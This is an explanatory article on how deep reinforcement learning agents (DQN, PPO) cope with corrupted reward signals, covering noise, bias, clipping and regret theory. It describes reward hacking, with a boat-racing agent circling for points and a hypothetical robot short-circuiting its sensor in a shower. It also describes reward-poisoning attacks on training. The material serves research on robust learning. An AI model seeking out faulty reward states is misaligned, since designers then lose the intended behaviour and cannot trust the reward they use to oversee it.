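# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents to corrupted reward signals

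## Deep Q-networks and the rewards they learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a single number that the agent receives after each action. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best, so it has only the rewards to learn from. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights based on the rewards.

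The method depends on correct rewards, but rewards are often wrong. A sensor may drift, a human trainer may make a mistake, a scoring program may have a bug, or someone may tamper with the numbers. Researchers who study robustness to corrupted rewards ask how much of the intended behaviour an agent can still learn despite these errors, and which changes to the learning method help.

### States, actions and Q-values

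The standard description of reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent is in a state (the situation it faces) and takes an action. The environment, such as a game or a simulated robot and its surroundings, returns a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

A good policy produces a high return rather than just a high next reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones weighted less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its original value.

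The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. Most methods below aim at the optimal Q-value, where the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew these values would need nothing else, since it could simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them through a relation known as the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After each step the algorithm moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum:

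Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and the quantity in square brackets is the target.

An agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 estimates the value of moving left at 2. It moves left, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the new estimate is 3.3, halfway between 2 and 4.6. If a faulty sensor had reported a reward of −1 instead of 1, the target would have been 2.6 and the new estimate 2.3. The reward is the only term in the target that comes from outside the agent. The other term comes from the agent's own estimate, which it built from earlier rewards.

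### How a deep Q-network learns

A table of Q-values works for a small maze, but a video game has far too many possible screens to give each its own entry. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, and called the result a deep Q-network (DQN).

The network's input is a stack of the last four game frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Preprocessing reduces each frame from a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels to a grey square of 84 by 84. The output is a Q-value estimate for each possible action, so one pass through the network evaluates all of the actions, which number between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it takes a random action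 instead, so that it can discover actions it has underrated. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

After each step, the agent stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. In a method called experience replay, each training update draws 32 records at random from a memory of the most recent million frames. For each record, it computes a target as in the example above, or uses the reward alone if the game ended at that step. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's current output. Random draws break up the correlation between consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. They also spread training over many past versions of the policy, which weakens a feedback loop in which an agent that currently favours moving left would learn almost entirely from the left side of the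 screen.

The replay memory stores the rewards the agent receives, including wrong ones. When the agent trains on one batch of 32 records per step, it uses each record about 32 times on average before newer records replace it.

The targets come from the network being trained, so each update to the network also shifts the targets. Later versions of DQN compute the targets with a second network, the target network, which is a frozen copy of the first that is refreshed only occasionally. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six extensions of DQN in one agent and refreshed its target network every 32,000 frames. One of these extensions, double DQN, corrects a bias that arises because the maximum in the target tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates. Double DQN uses one network to select the next action and the other to estimate its value.

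This material is old by the field's standards, but students still start with it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers replay and target networks before turning to the other family of methods relevant here.

### Policy-gradient methods and PPO

Policy-gradient methods train a network to output action probabilities directly, so they do not need Q-values. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, as measured by the advantage. In its simplest form the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is a learned estimate of the return from a state, so a wrong reward makes an action look better or worse than it was. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which limits how far one update can move the policy. With the usual setting of 0.2, if an action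 had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 does not improve the training objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The limit, called clipping, applies to probabilities and does not change the rewards. PPO has no replay memory; it collects a batch of fresh experience, makes several passes over it and discards it, so a wrong reward does not stay in the training data as long as it does in DQN. Within its batch, though, the reward affects the advantages of earlier steps as well as its own, and it also affects the training of V. PPO is now used for language models too, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the method to improve on.

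### Atari games and clipped rewards

Both families of methods were developed on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software through which agents play these games. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) give three reasons for using them: the games differ enough to require general competence, people find them hard and interesting, and an independent party designed them, so experimenters could not bias them towards a favoured algorithm. The reward at each step is the change in the game score, and agents are usually measured by their total score over one playthrough.

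The games are also convenient for studying corrupted rewards because the emulator supplies the exact score. An experimenter can corrupt the rewards that the agent learns from and still evaluate it on the true ones. Simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo offer the same advantage for tasks with continuous movement.

The score is an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximize it by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. The original emulator is also fully deterministic, so an agent can do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues added randomness to the software to address this.

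Scores vary so much in scale between games that it is hard to use one learning rate for all of them. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaving zeros unchanged. Many later agents do the same. Clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones, so a target worth 10 points and another worth 200 each count as 1. Evaluation still uses the full score, so even when the rewards are uncorrupted, the agent trains on a slightly different quantity from the one used to evaluate it. Clipping also limits the size of any single wrong reward, which makes it a crude defence against corruption, but it does not correct a reward with the wrong sign.

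### True and observed rewards

The true reward reflects what the designers want and is the standard by which they judge the agent. The observed reward is what the agent receives and learns from. Reward corruption is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this distinction with a corruption function, which takes the current state and the true reward and returns the observed reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high observed reward by hitting the same targets repeatedly in a small lagoon, but lost every race.

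The mildest kind of corruption is zero-mean noise, which is random error that averages to zero. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a noisy robot sensor by adding to each reward a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4. Any single reward may be far from the true value, but the average over many visits to the same situation approaches it.

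Biased errors in a reward signal do not average out. If a person rewarding a robot by hand sometimes looks away and misses three successes in ten, a success worth 1 earns an average reward of 0.7, however long training lasts. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes such errors with flip rates, the probabilities that one reward value replaces another. A confusion matrix lists these rates, with a row for each true value and a column for each observed one. Clipped Atari rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, so their matrix is three by three. If a true reward of 1 is observed as −1 with probability 0.2, as 0 with probability 0.1 and as 1 with probability 0.7, its expected observed value is 0.5.

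Random errors in the reward can still be biased. In another experiment, Romoff and colleagues replaced some rewards with a random number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The replacements average zero, so when 40% of rewards are replaced, a true reward of 1 averages 0.6.

Wang and colleagues use the same flip rates in every state. Under state-dependent corruption, the size or sign of the error depends on the situation the agent is in. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The sensor may work perfectly in every other room. In this example, as in the boat race with the lagoon, the agent can seek out the states where the reward is wrong.

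An adversary can also alter rewards deliberately. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) built 20-by-20 grid mazes with goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and no reward anywhere else. Whenever the agent reaches a goal, their attacker flips the sign of the reward with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.3, a goal worth 1 yields 0.4 on average. The attack is therefore biased, and it is also state-dependent because it changes rewards only at goals. These labels can overlap, since "deliberate" describes who causes an error and the others describe its statistics.

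### Why the damage happens in training

A DQN takes frames as input and outputs Q-values. The reward appears only in the targets that training uses to change the weights, so once the weights are fixed, corrupting the rewards does not affect how the agent plays. An agent that learned from corrupted rewards also keeps its bad policy after an engineer repairs the reward sensor, unless someone retrains it.

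This is why most research treats reward poisoning, the deliberate alteration of rewards to change what an agent learns, as an attack on training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) explains this reasoning and studies an exception. Some newer agents are transformers, the type of network behind language models. They use a record of their recent actions and rewards to choose what to do next, without any change to their weights, so a false reward can alter their behaviour immediately. An ordinary agent that keeps training after release also remains exposed.

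Disturbing an agent's observations is a different problem from corrupting its rewards. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, where the agent picks its action from the disturbed state and updates its policy with the disturbed reward. In the tennis-like game Pong, an altered frame that shows the ball in the wrong place can make a trained agent miss the next shot, but the agent plays normally again when the frames are clean. An altered reward does not affect the next shot, but during training it shifts the weights and so affects later games. Wang and colleagues, listing sources of reward noise, cite experiments in which small changes to game frames misled trained policies. Those experiments show how fragile the agents are to disturbed observations, but they give no evidence about false rewards.

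The two problems can still share a cause. If a program computes the reward from the same camera image that the agent uses to choose its actions, dirt on the lens corrupts both the image and the reward.

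## How reward errors change what Q-learning learns

A Q-learning update moves an estimate only part of the way towards its target, so after many visits the estimate reflects the average of the rewards the agent has observed. Errors that average to zero therefore cancel out in the long run and mainly slow learning. If the errors have a nonzero average, the agent learns the correct values for the corrupted rewards instead of for the true rewards.

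### The perturbed fixed point

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove a precise version of this. They consider Q-learning with a table of values and suppose that each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it comes from some other distribution, which can differ between states and actions. Let R̃(s, a) be the expected observed reward for taking action a in state s. With probability 1, the estimates converge to the only table Q̃ that satisfies

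Q̃(s, a) = R̃(s, a) + γ E[max Q̃(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′. This is the Bellman equation with the expected observed reward in place of the expected true reward. Q̃ is called a fixed point because computing the right-hand side from Q̃ gives Q̃ back.

The proof is short because corruption changes the rewards but not the states, actions or transitions. The agent is therefore running ordinary Q-learning in an environment with reward function R̃, and classical results guarantee that it converges if the learning rate shrinks at the right speed. The rates must add up to infinity, or the estimates could stall before they reach the answer, and the squares of the rates must have a finite sum, or the noise might never die out. A rate of 1/k at the kth update meets both conditions. Maity and Mitra also let the agent update every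 state and action at each iteration, whereas a game-playing agent updates only those it visits. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) note in *ADDQ* that tabular Q-learning converges in that case too, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state and action.

How far Q̃ lies from the true values depends on the size of the bias. If the expected error is at most b at every step, it changes the return of any policy by at most b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a bias of 0.01 per step can shift a value by 1. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) give a bound with the same term in *On Training in Imagination*, which studies agents that train inside a learned model of the environment with a learned reward model. Their full bound, which also covers errors in the environment model, held in all 525 configurations they tested. It describes the worst case, and the typical change in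 return was about 65 times smaller.

Even rare errors can do any amount of damage if nothing limits their size. In an example from Maity and Mitra, moving left in a certain state gives a reward of d, moving right gives −d, and what follows is equally good either way. If d = 1 and an attacker corrupts 1% of the rewards, reporting −299 for left and 299 for right, then left averages 0.99 − 2.99 = −2 and right averages 2, so the agent learns to go right. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would block this attack, because the worst possible report for left would be −1 and left would keep a positive average until the attacker corrupted half of the rewards.

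The theorem applies to tabular Q-learning, and deep Q-networks have no comparable guarantee. However, reward errors affect their loss function in a similar way. While the target network is frozen, the expected squared difference between the network's output and a noisy target equals the squared difference between the output and the average target, plus the target's variance. The variance does not depend on the weights being trained, so zero-mean noise does not move the minimum of the loss, but a bias does.

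### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

A biased reward does no lasting harm if the same actions still have the highest values. Multiplying all expected rewards by the same positive number keeps those actions the best, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the environment's transitions are. The human trainer who misses three successes in ten only scales the reward, if the miss rate is the same in every situation.

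Adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length. Over T steps, it adds c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) to the return, which is the same for every policy when T is fixed. If the agent's actions affect T, a positive c favours policies that prolong the episode and a negative c favours policies that end it sooner.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Designers use it on purpose to guide learning, but an accidental error of the same form also leaves the best policy unchanged. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it gives back on leaving. In the discounted sum over an episode, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the next, and so on, until only this remains:

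γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ does not depend on the policy. The other term vanishes if the task never ends or if the final state has zero potential. The optimal Q-value of every action in state s then falls by Φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues on the converse. Apart from positive scaling and constant shifts, potential-based shaping is the only change to transition rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment. Other errors can also be harmless in a particular environment. For example, if the best action's optimal Q-value exceeds the second-best action's by more than 2b/(1 − γ) in every state, a reward bias of size b or less cannot change which action is best.

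The condition on final states is easy to break. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that training commonly uses episodes of finite length, which may end in a state with any potential. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) use the condition to show why constant shifts are risky. Adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1), except at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero. A safe shift would therefore add c/(1 − γ) on the last step instead of c. With c at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 10, the discounted value of receiving 0.1 per step forever. A constant error adds only 0.1 on the last step, so it penalizes ending the episode by 9.9.

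An error that preserves the best policy can still make that policy harder to find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task where the potential rises towards zero as the agent nears its goal. Halfway to the goal, the agent earns a shaping reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, which ends the episode, but at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Episodes that end in lava and episodes that reach the goal have the same discounted total of shaping rewards, but early in training the immediate 0.5 can lead the agent to step into the lava. How well shaping works also depends on the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko shaped the rewards in a 25-by-25 grid with the best potential available, the optimal value of each state. An agent that started with all its Q-values at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

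### Three worked examples

Clipped Atari rewards are −1, 0 or 1. Suppose an error replaces each reward with probability e, and the other two values are equally likely as replacements. A true reward of 1 then arrives as 1 with probability 1 − e, as 0 with probability e/2 and as −1 with probability e/2, so it averages 1 − 1.5e. A true −1 averages −(1 − 1.5e), and a true 0 averages 0. The expected observed reward is therefore (1 − 1.5e)r, where r is the true reward. When e is below 2/3, the factor 1 − 1.5e is positive, so the best policy does not change. At 2/3, all three values are equally likely whatever the true reward, so the agent can learn nothing from them. Above 2/3, the factor is negative, so the agent learns to minimize the true reward.

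The number of observations needed to learn rises sharply well before that point, because the signal shrinks while the noise does not. When the true reward is 1, estimating the average observed reward with a standard error half the size of that average takes 4 observations at e = 0.2, 16 at e = 0.4 and 276 at e = 0.6.

When rewards are 0 or 1, flipping them at random shifts the expected reward as well as scaling it. If a 0 or a 1 is flipped with equal probability e = 0.1, the expected observed reward is 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the true reward. If 1,000 steps contain 10 true rewards, the agent observes about 9 of them, along with about 99 false ones from the 990 steps with no reward. More than nine in ten of the observed rewards are false, but the best policy stays the same in a game of fixed length.

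The best policy changes in a maze where reaching the goal ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, stepping onto the goal now yields 0.9 on average. Waiting one step first yields 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.991, so waiting is better, and the same is true at every later step. An agent that never reaches the goal collects an expected discounted total of 10. Under the true rewards, waiting a step would have reduced the value of the goal from 1 to 0.99.

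Experiments in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from demonstrations, show the same effect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that when the learned rewards were always positive, agents failed in every environment and their episodes always ran to the time limit. These rewards came from a trained network rather than random flips, but they create the same incentive to stay alive.

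The opposite happens in a task that gives +1 for every step the agent survives, such as balancing a pole. If errors flip 70% of these rewards to −1, the average observed reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. At γ = 0.99, balancing forever has a true value of 100 but an observed value of −40. Dropping the pole at once has an observed value of −0.4, so it becomes the best policy. This reversal happens when the flip rate exceeds one half.

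*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, isolates this problem with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should keep moving if every reward is +1 and leave if every reward is −1, so the best choice depends on the sign of the average reward. In one of the imitation experiments, where an episode could end in several ways, agents with negative learned rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral ones but succeeded less often.

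### Zero-mean noise and overestimation

Zero-mean noise leaves the fixed point unchanged but affects every finite training run. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) summarizes results showing that, on uncorrupted rewards, the error of tabular Q-learning shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many steps. The error also starts higher when rewards are noisier.

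Convergence also depends on a shrinking learning rate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* that, for the class of updates that includes Q-learning, the estimates cannot settle under noise if the rate stays constant. In the simplest case, where the agent estimates a single reward whose noise has standard deviation σ, a constant learning rate α leaves the estimate fluctuating with variance σ²α/(2 − α). At α = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation is about 23% of σ, however long training lasts.

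Noise enters the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) through r and through the Q-values of the next state, which the agent learned from earlier noisy rewards. Taking the maximum turns the noise in these Q-values into an upward bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) credits Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with identifying this effect in tabular Q-learning.

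Döring and colleagues calculate how large this overestimation must be in a simple case. An agent chooses between left and right, and each side leads to a state with k actions. All the actions on one side have the same average reward, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. After the agent has tried each action N times, its estimate for that side is too high by at least

γσ√(log k) / √(N π log 2)

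on average. If the right side has 10 actions that pay −0.1 on average with σ = 1, then after 16 tries of each, the bias is at least 0.25 at γ = 0.99. The estimate for going right is thus about 0.16 or more. If left reliably pays 0.1, its estimate is 0.099, and the agent tends to go the wrong way. Since the bias falls only with the square root of N, zero-mean noise can mislead a Q-learning agent for a long time before it averages out. Equal overestimation everywhere would not matter, as Döring and colleagues stress. The harm comes from differences, and those favour the noisiest actions.

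The overestimates also spread, because each one enters the targets for earlier states. Double DQN reduces the problem only partly, because one of its two networks is an older copy of the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead trains two value functions, each used to compute the other's targets. This reduced overestimation further and gave better overall results than Double DQN across 57 Atari games. However, Double Q-learning can underestimate values. None of these methods changes the reward r, so they help with noise in the estimates but don't correct a biased reward.

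Replay and averaging reduce the noise from reward errors. When an update averages over 32 records with independent reward errors, those errors add 1/32 as much variance as they would with a single record. Drawing the same record again repeats its error, so reducing the noise further takes more distinct records rather than more passes over the old ones. Averaged-DQN steadies the targets by averaging the outputs of several past networks.

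Prioritized replay, one of the six extensions in Rainbow, can amplify the effect of reward errors. It draws records more often when their targets are far from the current estimate, and a target may be far off only because the reward is wrong. Bista lists this among the method's risks. Suppose the true reward is always 0, one in ten arrives as 1, and future rewards play no role. Uniform replay settles on the average, 0.1. If the chance of drawing a record is proportional to its error, the estimate q settles where 0.1(1 − q)² = 0.9q², which gives q = 0.25. The standard method includes weights that counteract this distortion. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that uncorrected priorities worsen overestimation because, when target errors are positive on average, they favour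 the records with the largest positive errors, which push the estimates up further.

### Policy gradients under noisy rewards

Simple policy-gradient methods take no maximum over estimated values, so they avoid this bias. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic method from 1992. It plays K episodes with the current policy and then adjusts the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose each reward carries independent zero-mean noise with variance σ². The noise is unrelated to the action the agent chose, so its effect on that action's probability averages to zero, and the expected update equals the noise-free one. The price is additional variance of at most

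σ²HW² / (K(1 − γ)²)

where H is the number of steps in an episode and W² measures how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the network's weights. Doubling the number of episodes halves this limit.

Biased rewards produce a second error term, the gradient of the total expected bias, which does not shrink as K grows. It is zero only where small changes to the policy do not affect the total expected bias. Adding a constant to every reward meets this condition when episodes have a fixed length, so it is as harmless here as in Q-learning.

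The variance formula can also guide spending when rewards cost money, for example because people provide them. A fixed budget can buy a few accurate rewards or many noisy ones. If an episode's rewards cost c and have noise variance σ²(c), the limit on the added variance is smallest where c × σ²(c) is smallest. Averaging rewards from n annotators whose errors are independent and zero-mean divides the variance by n but multiplies the cost by n, so by this measure it is no better than spending the money on more episodes. Paying for accuracy is worthwhile only if the variance falls proportionally faster than the cost rises.

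The theorem does not apply directly to PPO because PPO's clipping acts differently on positive and negative advantages, and noise can change an advantage's sign. PPO's value network also retains errors from earlier batches.

### Rare extreme rewards

All of the convergence results so far for zero-mean noise assume that the noise has finite variance. Some quantities used as rewards do not have finite variance, such as transmission times in wireless networks and the running times of certain search algorithms. Their distributions have heavy tails, which means that extreme values, though rare, occur too often to average out at the usual speed. For example, the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.4, where the probability of exceeding x is x^−1.4, has a mean of 3.5, but about one draw in 630 exceeds 100 and one in 16,000 exceeds 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single reward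 of 1,000 moves an estimate by about 100, and it then takes about 44 ordinary updates to bring that error below 1.

Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested this distribution on temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate towards a reward plus a later estimate. Q-learning is one such method, but their experiments only predicted the value of each state, so they did not involve the maximum that Q-learning takes over actions. They added zero-mean noise from this distribution to the rewards of a random 64-state process. The prediction error did not vanish and in some runs grew, even though the experiment used a small learning rate, averaged the estimates over time and confined the weights to a fixed range. The method failed again with 256 states, a tail index of 1.2 and a learning rate that shrank as 1/t. A variant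 that discards extreme updates worked on the same rewards.

Nguyen and colleagues show that Q-learning can still converge when reward noise has infinite variance, depending on how fast the learning rate shrinks. If the noise has a finite pth moment (the average of its absolute value raised to the power p) for some p above 1, then learning rates proportional to k^−ξ give convergence whenever ξ is above 1/p and at most 1. With a tail index of 1.4, ξ must exceed about 0.71, whereas with finite variance it need only exceed 0.5. When ξ is 1/p or less, they construct noise under which the estimates do not converge.

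That guarantee applies only in the limit, so an actual run can still have very large errors, which may be what happened in the experiment with the 1/t rate. Agrawal, Maguluri and Zubeldia (2026), in *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise*, derive bounds on the error after a given number of steps. For Pareto-like noise, these bounds shrink to zero only if the tail index is above 4, though they expect that tighter bounds are possible. They also warn that averaging the estimates over time, a standard way to reduce variance, can leave large errors more likely than a faster-shrinking learning rate would.

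Clipped Atari rewards cannot have heavy tails, since they stay between −1 and 1. But clipping can turn zero-mean noise into a bias. If the true reward is 0 and the noise is a Pareto draw minus the distribution's mean of 3.5, about 83% of the observed rewards are negative and 17% are positive. DQN's clipping replaces the negative rewards with −1 and the positive ones with 1, so the average drops from 0 to about −0.65.

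## Reward errors that depend on the state the agent is in

In the worked examples above, the flip rates were the same in every state, so the agent's behaviour could not change how often it received a false reward. When the corruption depends on the state, an agent that maximizes observed reward learns to visit the states where the error is in its favour, so false rewards become more common as it learns. Suppose one tile in a 5-by-5 grid has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent moving at random is on that tile about one step in 25. A Q-learning agent that has found the tile stays there, and from then on nearly every reward it observes is false. A confusion matrix that ignores the state cannot describe this pattern, which can also arise when a reward model responds to the wrong pixels.

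Even a small error can change which policy earns the most observed reward. Everitt and colleagues note that in the boat race with the lagoon, circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, which still made it the better policy for the observed reward. The error in their shower example is extreme, since the robot can't earn more from any amount of housework than from standing under the water.

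### Corrupt rewards and regret

Everitt and colleagues describe such cases with a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. The corruption function C then gives the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward where the sensor works. The function is deterministic, so every visit to the shower gives the same false reading.

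Regret measures how much true reward the agent loses because of the corruption. It is the expected total true reward of the best policy over t steps, minus that of the agent. The environment could be any in a given class, and the agent is not told which. The agent's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any environment of that class.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class of problems contains every combination of true reward function and corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove in their No Free Lunch theorem that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy.

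The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A state with true reward r in the original has true reward 1 − r in the mirror image, and the corruption function becomes C_s(1 − x), where x is the new true reward. The observed reward is therefore C_s(1 − (1 − r)) = C_s(r), the same as in the original. Since the transitions are also the same, the agent has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. If its expected total true reward over t steps is G in the original, it is t − G in the mirror image.

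Let M be the highest total that any policy can achieve in the original environment and m the lowest. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and collects t − m, so the agent's regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest completes the argument, because that value is the highest regret any policy could have.

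For example, a robot can divide 100 steps between the shower and the kitchen. In one environment, each step in the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and each step in the shower earns 0. In the other, these rewards are swapped, but the sensor readings are the same. Staying in one room the whole time gives a regret of 0 in one environment and 100 in the other. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 50 in both, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

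With more states, the worst case is worse than the factor of two suggests. If the agent can stay on any of 25 tiles, it spends at most 4% of its time on at least one of them. The class includes an environment with the same observed rewards where only that tile has any true reward. In that environment, ignoring travel time, the agent loses at least 96% of the reward it could have earned.

The theorem relies on the very strong premise that every corruption function is possible. The observed reward then carries no information about the true one, and Everitt and colleagues themselves say that the result is not surprising. The mirror image of an environment without errors is one where almost every state is corrupt and the worst state has the highest observed reward. Few designers would take that possibility seriously, and checking a single reward could rule it out. The theorem is useful mainly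 because it shows that designers must say how they think observed and true rewards are related. The assumption that the two never differ by more than a small amount fails in the shower and in the boat race, where the observed reward is high and the true one is close to zero.

Designers can also restrict the agent's policies instead of the errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about when a substitute for the true reward is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the substitute's return while lowering the true return. If the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, the only unhackable substitutes are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, other unhackable substitutes exist under a mild condition.

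### Why limits on corruption are not enough

To get around the theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume designers know that some states, perhaps including the laboratory that built the robot, are safe, meaning their observed rewards are certainly correct. Designers also know that at most q of the other states, called risky, are corrupt. The researchers also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and good states are common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

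Two idealized agents can still fail under these conditions. Both are Bayesian, meaning they assign a probability to each possible environment and update it with experience. One maximizes the expected observed reward, much as tabular Q-learning does in the long run. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward, but even this agent may not learn to distrust the shower.

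However, the agent may be unable to tell which states are corrupt. Suppose there are six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles on the state it believes is best, say the one with an observed reward of 1. If all the rewards are correct, this is the best choice. But in another environment of the same class, the states with the highest and lowest observed rewards have swapped true values, so the chosen state is worth only 1/6 and the state with an observed reward of 1/6 is worth 1. The observations are identical, so the agent makes the same choice and loses 5/6 of a point per step. With n risky states the loss is 1 − 1/n, which is close to the maximum when n is large. The safe states do not help, because in this construction they all have the lowest reward.

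This is again a worst-case result. An agent that considers the swap unlikely will do well on average if its beliefs are accurate. If faults occurred at random, they would rarely affect the state the agent prefers most. But in the boat race and the shower, the fault makes the state attractive, so an agent that searches harder for high rewards is more likely to find faulty states.

### Learning about a state from other states

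An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so a robot that gets a false reward reading in the shower has no other evidence to correct it. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another. For instance, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is useful.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit of decoupled feedback with two states whose rewards are 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a report on both rewards from each state. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be correct, because if they were wrong, both states would be corrupt.

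In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the majority of reports are correct. If every state meets either condition, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximizes true reward falls to zero. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee of how quickly the agent learns. Its proof relies on a random walk, and for a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, the resulting upper bound on the expected learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

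Majority voting works against sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is, but not when the source itself is wrong. If a supervisor mistakenly thinks that showering is useful work, the agent will get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such errors need different assumptions. They also doubt that watching a person act is enough, because a person's actions mostly give information about nearby states.

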